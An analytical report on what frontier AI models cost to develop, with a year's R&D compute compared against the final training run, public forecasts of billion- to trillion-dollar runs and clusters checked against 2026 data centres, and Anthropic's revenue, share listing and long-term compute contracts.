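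MiniMax fits this prediction. Its share was more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's even though it also spent far less. Z.ai may have learned from Claude too, but the evidence is weak. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked up that habit from text on the web.

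Denain and Wu acknowledge that three companies are too few to settle the question. The evidence for the prediction comes only from MiniMax, which looks much like the other two when Hailuo is excluded. The companies also sell different products, and the OpenAI figure covers an earlier period than most of the Chinese spending.

Even precise shares from many companies would not be conclusive. A follower that trains on a stronger model's answers may need a smaller final run as well as fewer experiments, and its share would then stay the same even though it saved money on both. A better test would compare the total cost for the first company to reach a given level of performance with the total cost for companies that reached it later.

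### Anthropic's accounts

Denain and Wu hoped that further stock market listings would provide more data. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and an amended version with third-quarter results on 2 November. Both detail the company's compute costs but do not separate final training runs from other research, so Anthropic can't be added to the comparison as a fourth company.

The first two rows of the table come from the prospectus, and the other two are estimates by Tom's Hardware. The cost of revenue is mainly what Anthropic spends running Claude for paying customers.

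| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 | Anthropic's filing |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | 1.02 | 2.38 | Anthropic's filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | Tom's Hardware |

The last row is the total minus the two rows above it. It is a minimum because the estimate for free access is a maximum. On these figures, at least two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, compared with about half in the same period a year earlier. Spending on these uses grew almost fivefold, while the cost of serving customers slightly more than doubled.

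The $5.93 billion includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, so the company spent less than that on training. Its own use is likely to be considerable. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. A shortage of compute also affected how Anthropic divided its spending. The company said in the filing that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it might have spent more on serving them if it could have got the chips.

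In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $18.808 billion out of $34.502 billion in operating expenses, as CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reported. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter, 4.8 times as much as a year earlier. The same kind of subtraction, together with Tom's Hardware's figure for revenue per dollar of compute, gives the bill for each of the preceding quarters:

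| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure |
|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $2.0 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $2.9 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $3.4 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion |

Part of the third-quarter jump in Anthropic's compute spending came from higher prices, so its computing power grew by less than its spending. About half of that quarter's compute bill, $5.0 billion, was for compute under short-term commitments, which Anthropic said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and compute accounts for about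 $4.3 billion of that increase. The third-quarter accounts are unaudited.

### How fast the leaders' bills are growing

Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023 and OpenAI's about threefold. Both growth rates include spending on inference as well as research.

OpenAI has not published accounts like those Anthropic had to file, so its yearly figures come from leaks, projections and announcements. The leaked figures for 2024, with Epoch AI's adjustment for research, are the $5 billion for R&D and $1.8 billion for inference, a total of $6.8 billion. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute alone. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI. Growth from $6.8 billion to $50 billion in two years is about 2.7-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's rate.

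OpenAI's $1.8 billion for inference in 2024 is probably well below the full cost of running its models that year. Microsoft also ran them in its own products, such as Copilot, and presumably paid for that computing itself.

### What a billion-dollar run implies

Dividing the cost of the final runs by their share of spending gives the whole R&D compute bill:

R&D compute = cost of final runs ÷ share spent on final runs

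Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a final run and releases nothing else that year. If final runs take 23 per cent of its R&D compute, as at MiniMax, its total R&D compute bill is about $4.3 billion. If they take 10 per cent, as at OpenAI in 2024, the total is $10 billion. The other $3.3 billion to $9 billion goes on experiments, data generation and models it never releases.

Most developers release several models a year, which raises the total cost further. If the billion-dollar run made up four fifths of the cost of all final runs, as GPT-4.5 did by the estimate above, the final runs would cost $1.25 billion together. If final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of R&D compute spending, as they did at OpenAI, R&D compute would cost about $13 billion. Staff costs would be on top of that. They equalled 34 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 39 per cent at Z.ai, though both companies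 have far smaller budgets.

The $10 billion is best understood as the yearly research budget of a company that can do a billion-dollar training run. Much of what the researchers learn also goes into later models, so the figure shouldn't be read as the price of one model.

The cost of final runs can also be estimated from total R&D spending. If final runs took 10 to 23 per cent of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware attributes to training, research and internal use at Anthropic, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion in the first half of 2026. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 goes to R&D, and a tenth of that half goes to final runs, those runs would cost $2.5 billion, so a single run of more than $1 billion would be quite possible. Both estimates depend on the assumption that shares from 2024 and 2025 still apply.

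The share of spending that goes to final runs may have dropped in 2025 and recovered in 2026. Developers choose how much compute to put into a final run, and OpenAI used less for GPT-5's than for GPT-4.5's even though its research budget was growing. Epoch AI thought that OpenAI had been under pressure to release GPT-5 quickly, and expected the next flagship model to use more compute again.

Reinforcement learning has low hardware utilization, so including more of it in final runs could raise the share. The 2024 estimate assumed this stage was small compared with pre-training.

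AI systems that take part in research could widen the gap between the cost of developing a model and the cost of its final training run. When a model writes code, proposes experiments and analyses the results, its inference counts as R&D compute but not as part of any final run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to speed up AI development, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In the amended filing, the company said that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If AI systems can run many more experiments than human researchers could, spending on experiments may grow faster than spending on final runs.

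Fast growth also makes the share harder to measure. When spending grows fourfold a year, it rises about 41 per cent each quarter. A researcher who matched a model with the wrong quarter's budget would get the share wrong by about that much, even with perfect data on the run and the budget. Denain and Wu use a one-quarter lag as a rough rule for all models, but the real delay may be longer for a large new model than for an update to an old one.

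## How forecasts reach a hundred billion and a trillion dollars

The largest sums in public forecasts are mostly for clusters, while the smaller ones are mostly for single training runs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has predicted training runs costing $1 billion and $10 billion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI extrapolated the costs of both training runs and clusters to 2030 and got lower figures.

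### Amodei's forecasts for single runs

In August 2023 Amodei suggested that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might exist by 2025 (Fortune, 2024). He gave the venture capital firm a16z a similar forecast that year, with the cost of the most expensive models rising from about $100 million to several billion dollars, "perhaps even $10B", in 2025. At the top of that range, costs would have grown tenfold a year, while Cottier and colleagues later measured growth of 2.4-fold a year.

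By April 2024 he expected the larger figure to arrive a little later. He told the journalist Ezra Klein that models then in training would cost closer to $1 billion and come out late that year or early the next. He expected costs of $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, as The Decoder reported. He described the cost of a run as the number of chips multiplied by the time a developer rents them for. This rental method explains much of the gap between his $100 million figure and the amortized estimate of $40 million for GPT-4.

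On a June 2024 podcast by Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, Amodei spoke of "ten or a hundred billion" in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027 (*Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*, 2024). Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* interpreted both figures as the cost of training a model.

Five months later, in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he guessed that most frontier developers were working at a scale of about $1 billion, "plus or minus a factor of three". He expected a few billion dollars in 2025 and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. He now used the $100 billion figure for the cost of the clusters that developers would want to build by 2027. His new forecasts for training runs imply that costs will grow roughly threefold a year, which is much closer to the historical rate than his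 2023 forecasts were.

### Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024 in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. He started from the cluster that trained GPT-4 and assumed that training compute would keep growing 3.2-fold (half an order of magnitude) a year.

| Year | Compute relative to GPT-4's cluster | H100-equivalents | Cluster cost | Power |
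|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 10 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 100 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 1,000 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 10,000 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

Aschenbrenner considered the rental cost of a training run misleading because a developer can't rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months, and also needs it for experiments, failed runs and other models. He estimated that GPT-4's cluster cost about $500 million, based on renting 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour each for two to three years. Buying 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each gives the same total if chips make up half the cost of a cluster.

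For later clusters, Aschenbrenner assumed that compute per dollar would improve by about 35 per cent a year. With compute growing 3.16-fold a year, costs would then grow about 2.3-fold a year (3.16 ÷ 1.35). At that rate, $500 million in 2022 becomes only about $450 billion in 2030. Starting instead from 2024, when 100,000 H100s would have cost $5 billion at his prices, gives about $830 billion. He called his numbers very rough, and he expected the need to build new power plants to raise the price. Growing from $500 million in 2022 to $1 trillion in 2030 takes a 2.6-fold increase each year, which is not far above the rate Cottier and colleagues found for training runs. His total is so large mainly because he started from the price of a whole cluster.

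He also forecast that total investment in AI computing, including the chips that serve customers, would double each year, from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, $2 trillion in 2028 and $8 trillion in 2030. He thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, would not necessarily need the largest cluster, and that one costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough. He suggested that the trillion-dollar cluster might require a "national consortium".

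### Epoch AI's projections

Epoch AI's study of 500 AI supercomputers projected that the leading system of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extrapolated several trends to the same year:

- Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and reaches 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP for the largest models, about 200 times the estimate for Grok 4.
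- The amortized cost of a training run grows two- to threefold a year, with a measured trend of 2.5.
- The purchase price of the hardware in the largest clusters grows 1.9-fold a year and reaches about $200 billion.
- The power that the largest runs need grows 2.1-fold a year and reaches about 10 gigawatts.

The report put the amortized cost of an individual model in 2030 at "billions of dollars", far below the price of the cluster. It based its case for continued growth on trends that had held for more than a decade and spending plans that already extended to 2028. It named investors' willingness to pay as the largest uncertainty.

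Epoch AI's $200 billion and Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion are both cluster prices for about the same date. Most of the gap comes from the growth rate. Over eight years, growth of 2.6-fold a year produces an increase about twelve times as large as growth of 1.9-fold a year does. Epoch AI also counted only hardware, while Aschenbrenner included the building and the power supply. His 100 million H100-equivalents fall within the range of 20 million to 400 million that an earlier Epoch AI study considered physically possible for a single run in 2030.

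### Converting a cluster into a run

A run uses up only part of a cluster's life. If the cluster loses its value evenly over that life, then:

Cost of run = price of cluster × days used ÷ (365 × life in years)

A $100 billion cluster that lasts four years loses about $68 million of value a day, so a 100-day run on the whole cluster costs about $7 billion. The same run on a $1 trillion cluster costs about $70 billion. The table shows how the cost changes with the length of the run.

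| Cluster | Price | 60-day run | 100-day run | 260-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's, by Aschenbrenner's estimate | $500 million | $21 million | $34 million | $89 million |
| Typical one-gigawatt site, 2026 | $38 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.6 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Amodei's cluster for 2027 | $100 billion | $4.1 billion | $6.8 billion | $18 billion |
| Epoch AI's projection for 2030 | $200 billion | $8.2 billion | $14 billion | $36 billion |
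| Aschenbrenner's for 2030 | $1 trillion | $41 billion | $68 billion | $178 billion |

The conversion gives results close to two estimates that used other methods. For GPT-4, it gives $34 million, while Cottier and colleagues calculated $40 million from chip-hours. For 100 days at a one-gigawatt site, the table gives $2.6 billion, while Epoch AI's cost model gives $2.3 billion, based on $8.5 billion a year. Epoch AI's lower figure implies that the equipment lasts longer than four years on average.

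Treating the price of a cluster as the cost of one training run overstates the run's cost about fifteenfold. If Amodei's $100 billion were the cost of one run, as the June 2024 interview suggested, a 100-day run would need a cluster worth almost $1.5 trillion, more than Aschenbrenner expected for 2030. If the $100 billion is instead the price of a cluster, it is well below the "hundreds of billions" Aschenbrenner expected for 2028.

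### The run forecasts against 2026

Amodei predicted a billion-dollar training run too early, though by less than it first appears. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 cost about $390 million to train and Grok 4, released in mid-2025, about $490 million. Both costs are within a factor of three of $1 billion, the margin he gave in November 2024, but they are below his 2023 forecasts of several billion dollars by 2025.

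Nobody outside the companies can check whether training costs have reached the $5 billion to $10 billion he expected by 2026, because no one has published an estimate for a closed frontier model released this year. But the size of the available clusters makes a training run that expensive unlikely. In September 2026 the largest AI data centre in operation was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with a capacity of 946 megawatts. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost about $36 billion, and using all of it for 100 days would cost about $2.5 billion. A $10 billion run would have needed four such sites for 100 days.

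Amodei's numbers fit a year of R&D compute much better than a single training run, since OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025. If he meant everything a company spends on developing its next model, spending reached $10 billion about when he said it would. That reading is generous, because his description of chips rented by the hour suggests he meant a single run.

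### The cluster forecasts against 2026

Aschenbrenner forecasts a 2026 cluster of a million H100-equivalents that costs tens of billions of dollars and draws one gigawatt. That gigawatt is the total power of the site, because he allowed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent including cooling. Epoch AI ranks data centres by IT power, which covers chips, servers and networks but not cooling, so the power figures need to be put on the same basis before his cluster is compared with Colossus 2.

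Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that the power OpenAI discloses is IT power, and says that its estimate of OpenAI's chips would be up to about 30 per cent lower if the figure were total power. This implies that a site's total power is at most about 1.4 times its IT power. By this rough conversion, Colossus 2 draws between 0.95 and 1.35 gigawatts in total. By November, the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken Colossus 2 with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At the same ratio, its total power would be up to 1.5 gigawatts.

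Colossus 2 also matches the other columns. Its owner plans to expand it to 1,531 megawatts and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, at a cost of $58 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the same ratio of chips to power, its present capacity would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, close to the 3.2-fold growth Aschenbrenner assumed.

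A site this large is not necessarily a single training cluster of the same size. Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI, and any large site may serve customers as well as train models. The best public evidence on actual runs is OpenAI's remark that GPT-6 Astra was its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. If each chip is equivalent to two or three H100s, 100,000 of them would provide 200,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Aschenbrenner's figure. The run could have used many more chips, but the available evidence supports his forecast for the size of sites and does not yet show training runs of that size.

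His forecast of about $500 billion in total investment for 2026 was too low. Epoch AI estimated that worldwide capital expenditure on AI chips and data centres was running at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, a level he had not expected until 2027.

The later rows assume lower prices than today's. The planned Colossus 2 costs about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, while 100 million H100-equivalents for $1 trillion would cost $10,000 each. Reaching that price requires compute per dollar to improve by about a third each year until 2030. Aschenbrenner assumed a similar rate, and Epoch AI's estimates of past improvement range from 30 to 49 per cent a year. The price per gigawatt is harder to reconcile.

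| Estimate | Price | Power | Price per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, GPT-4's cluster, 2022 | $500 million | 10 MW, total | $50 billion |
| Epoch AI, typical US site, 2026 | $38 billion | 1 GW, IT | $38 billion |
| Epoch AI, Colossus 2 when complete | $58 billion | 1.53 GW, IT | $38 billion |
| Epoch AI, leading system of June 2030 | $200 billion | 9 GW | $22 billion |
| Aschenbrenner, 2030 | $1 trillion | 100 GW, total | $10 billion |

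Aschenbrenner assumed that the cost of computing would fall each year but that the power needed per unit of computing would stay constant, so his price per gigawatt falls sharply. Epoch AI has estimated a cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. At that price, a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost $3 trillion, and $1 trillion would buy 33 gigawatts. That would be enough to power 100 million H100-equivalents only if chips did about three times as much computing per watt as he assumed. Such a gain is plausible, and it would make a trillion-dollar cluster easier to power than he expected.

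Epoch AI's projection also looks low at present. It puts a system at $200 billion in June 2030, which at 1.9-fold growth a year implies a price of about $20 billion in late 2026. Colossus 2's operating capacity is worth about $36 billion, although that price includes the building. From $36 billion, prices would have to grow about 1.6-fold a year to reach $200 billion in mid-2030, or slightly more than double each year to reach $1 trillion by the end of 2030. If the computing power of sites keeps growing 3.3-fold a year while compute per dollar improves by 35 per cent a year, prices will grow about 2.4-fold a year, which would be enough to reach $1 trillion by then. But that pace is based on less than two years of growth.

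The table sums up the forecasts. "Early" means that the forecast date came before the event.

| Forecast | Quantity | Growth a year | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: $1 billion in 2024 | One run | 10-fold | Early |
| Amodei, 2023: up to $10 billion in 2025 | One run | 10-fold | Early |
| Amodei, 2024: $5–10 billion or more by 2026 | One run | about 3-fold from November 2024 | Probably early, no direct estimate |
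| Cottier and colleagues, 2024: $1 billion at the start of 2027 | One run | 2.4-fold | Cannot be checked; Grok 4 was ahead of the trend in 2025 |
| Amodei, 2024: $100 billion by 2027 | Cluster | not given | Open; needs a site of about 2.6 GW |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: tens of billions in 2026 | Cluster | 2.6-fold | On time for sites, unconfirmed for runs |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: $500 billion in 2026 | All AI investment | 2-fold | Late, since spending was higher |
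| Epoch AI, 2025: $200 billion in 2030 | Cluster hardware | 1.9-fold | Open, with prices ahead of the trend |

### How long a run can last

Longer training runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. In a sample of 38 models, Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

This can't continue, because chips and methods improve while a run is under way. Take a developer that wants a model ready by a certain date and has to decide when to start training. An earlier start gives more time for computation, but it commits the developer to older chips and older algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress is worth a threefold increase in compute each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year. The best length for the run is the point at which an extra day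 of training adds as much as a day of waiting for progress would:

Longest useful run = 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The confidence interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the formula would give less than six months, so AI systems that sped up research would shorten training runs. On the past trend, training time would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Training time may already have stopped growing, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months.

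Once training runs stop getting longer, their cost can grow only as fast as the price of the clusters they use. According to Epoch AI, the price of cluster hardware grew 1.9-fold a year and training time grew 1.4-fold. Multiplying these rates gives 2.7, close to the 2.5-fold annual growth in run costs. Starting from Grok 4's $490 million, five years of growth gives $48 billion at 2.5-fold a year and $12 billion at 1.9-fold. The lower figure is close to the $14 billion that the conversion gives for a $200 billion cluster, which explains how Epoch AI could expect such a cluster and still put the cost of a model in the billions.

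Developers can compensate by using more chips. Splitting a training run across several data centres, as Google reported doing for Gemini Ultra, would let them use more chips than one site holds. Splitting the run would also reduce the difficulty of supplying 10 gigawatts in one place, which is more than all but the largest power stations generate. Aschenbrenner thought electricity would be the tightest constraint. The 100-gigawatt cluster he forecast would use 876 terawatt-hours a year, a fifth of US electricity production. He calculated that natural gas could power it with about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. The plants would cost a tenth as much as the cluster. He blamed permits and climate commitments for most of the difficulty in supplying the power.

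### The leading labs' share of the world's chips

A developer can increase its compute faster than the world produces chips as long as other users have chips to give up. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter, the world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Basis of the estimate |
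|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Disclosed power capacity |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | A leaked OpenAI memo and known sites |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Two known sites and smaller ones |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4–5 million | Google's statements on its cloud business |
| Meta's frontier lab | part of Meta's 2.3 million | Third-party estimates |

The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image and video generators, and research in fields such as biology. OpenAI and Anthropic, which grew fastest, together had 15 to 20 per cent.

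Epoch AI illustrates how long this headroom would last with a calculation that assumes the two companies start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years, passes 80 per cent within five, and would reach 100 per cent after five and a half. If all five leading developers grew at that rate from a combined 45 per cent, they would reach 100 per cent in less than three years.

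The assumed rates have some support. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, from 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The company expected its data centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. The hyperscalers, by contrast, have raised their capital expenditure by a steady 70 per cent a year. But Epoch AI warns that a couple of years of data do not establish a stable trend, and calls its estimates of developers' compute tentative.

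Buying out other users is also expensive, because many hold their chips under long contracts. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025, to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI estimated in June that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it was growing three- to fourfold. A developer short of chips may have to choose between using them for larger training runs and using them to serve paying customers.

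### What fourfold growth would cost

Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their compute can't grow fourfold a year unless the world's total AI compute does too. Epoch AI calculates that this would require capital expenditure to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even after allowing for cheaper computing.

How fast spending must grow depends on how fast compute per dollar improves. In 2025 the hyperscalers' spending grew 1.7-fold and the world's stock of AI compute tripled, so the ratio of compute to spending rose 1.76-fold. At that rate, fourfold annual growth in compute would need spending to grow 2.3-fold a year. Chips have historically become only about 30 per cent more cost-effective a year, and if that were the only improvement, spending would have to triple each year. The table projects these rates forward. Its last column follows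 Epoch AI in assuming that $1 trillion is almost 1 per cent of the world's annual output.

| Growth in spending | Growth in compute | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 as share of today's world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 3-fold, as in 2025 | $1.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | $4.9 trillion | under 5% |
| 2.3-fold | 4-fold, with 2025's gains | $2.3 trillion | $5.3 trillion | $12 trillion | about 11% |
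| 3.1-fold | 4-fold, with historical chip gains | $3.1 trillion | $9.6 trillion | $30 trillion | over 25% |

Aschenbrenner's forecast of $8 trillion for 2030 lies between the first two rows. As a precedent for such a large investment boom, he cited British railway investment in the 1840s, which totalled about 40 per cent of the country's annual output. The same share of US output would be $11 trillion over a decade. His own forecast, with the odd-numbered years filled in, totals about $16 trillion over seven years, most of it in the last two.

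Amodei arrived at similar magnitudes in *Dario Amodei*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts that year and that this amount would triple annually, to perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion annually. The purchase price would be far higher, about $11 trillion at Epoch AI's current price, and the industry would have to spend it in 2029 if it built all 300 gigawatts that year.

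He does not act on his own steepest extrapolation. Developers have to reserve data centres a year or two before they use them, and Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, it could justify spending $1 trillion on compute in 2027. But Fortune (2026) reported him saying that if the company spent that much and revenue came in at $800 billion, "there's no hedge on Earth" that could save it from bankruptcy. So even a company that thinks the boom will probably continue has reason to order less than the trend implies.

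### Whether economic growth could lift the limit

Epoch AI thinks spending could keep growing this fast only if AI "starts to dramatically accelerate economic growth". The argument for expecting this is that white-collar workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so AI that did even a modest part of their work could pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. *AI in 2030* estimates that doubling output on half of all remote work tasks would raise US economic output by 7 to 10 per cent. It also cites an economic model in which a large enough training run can automate all work, and the best level of AI investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output.

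Amodei also expects faster economic growth, but he thinks the economy will still limit how fast compute can grow. He told Patel that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year, whereas compute was growing threefold. "At some point you run out of money in the economy," he said. If the economy grew by 20 per cent a year, data centres took a constant share of output, and chips kept improving by 35 per cent a year, compute could grow only about 1.6-fold a year.

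Faster economic growth alone therefore delays the limit only slightly. Suppose AI investment starts at 1 per cent of world output in 2027 and grows 2.3-fold a year. It would reach a fifth of output after about 3.8 years if the economy grew by 3 per cent a year, and after about 4.7 years if the economy grew by 20 per cent. The case for lifting the limit depends much more on whether AI becomes profitable enough for investors to put that much of world output into it. It also depends on whether AI speeds up improvements in chips and algorithms, which would let developers make the same progress with less spending.

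If investment stops growing, training can still expand for some years. Spending $1 trillion a year would keep adding to the stock of chips, each year's purchases would include better chips, and developers could keep training new models on their existing machines.

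## How companies finance training, and who can keep up

Companies can finance training with money from customers, new shareholders or hyperscalers, with contracts that spread payments over many years, or with loans secured on chips and buildings. Anthropic uses all of these, and its share listing in November 2026 made many of the terms public.

### Revenue and share sales

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026). In the first half of the year, the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running Claude for paying customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware. It spent the rest on research and staff.

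Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months, despite an operating loss of $1.3 billion. This is possible because some expenses, such as pay in shares, use no cash. Anthropic could therefore pay for its current operations out of sales, but not for its expansion. Its commitments for the year to September 2027 total $70.7 billion, more than a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, which would be about $68 billion.

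Selling shares brings in money that the company never has to repay, but it gives new owners a share of any profit. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and sold shares at $83 each. Of the $81.3 billion raised, about $79.4 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*. Part of Google's purchase fulfilled an earlier promise.

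The two sales raised about $105 billion, enough to cover a year and a half of commitments at the coming year's rate. Anthropic already had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Infobae. Together these sums would cover just over half of the commitments due before the end of 2030. Further share sales may be harder because the shares, which opened at $111.50, closed at $81.90 the following Tuesday, below the offer price, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*.

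### Hyperscalers' cash and long contracts

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for chips from the profits of their older businesses. Younger AI companies have relied on that money from the start. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports that Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in Anthropic in 2023, and that Anthropic spent much of it on their cloud services. Newer funding has more conditions. Google can make $30 billion conditional on revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

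The hyperscalers are also running short of their own cash. Epoch AI found that their capital expenditure was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by late 2026. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for new buildings and equipment, so after that they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding at the same rate.

A long contract lets a developer use chips without buying them. The cloud company pays for the data centre, and the developer pays as capacity becomes available. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The table shows Anthropic's largest named deals. The amounts and terms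 come from Tom's Hardware, except the newer Google figure, which comes from Infobae.

| Supplier | Amount | Until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, equipment leases | $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
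| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda lacks a site in time |

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon the minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers have no such obligation, as Kahn pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Tom's Hardware estimated that the five deals with the largest stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers had delivered everything. That is one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

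### Why the published totals differ

Between September and November, press totals for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The company signed new contracts in that time, but most of the difference comes from what each total includes.

| Total | Published | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | 29 September | Expected spending over a decade, from a confidential draft of the prospectus |
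| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion in signed deals plus $125–150 billion in expected chip deliveries |
| $782–807 billion | Late October | The named deals added together, including upper limits and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total, without the expected deliveries |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

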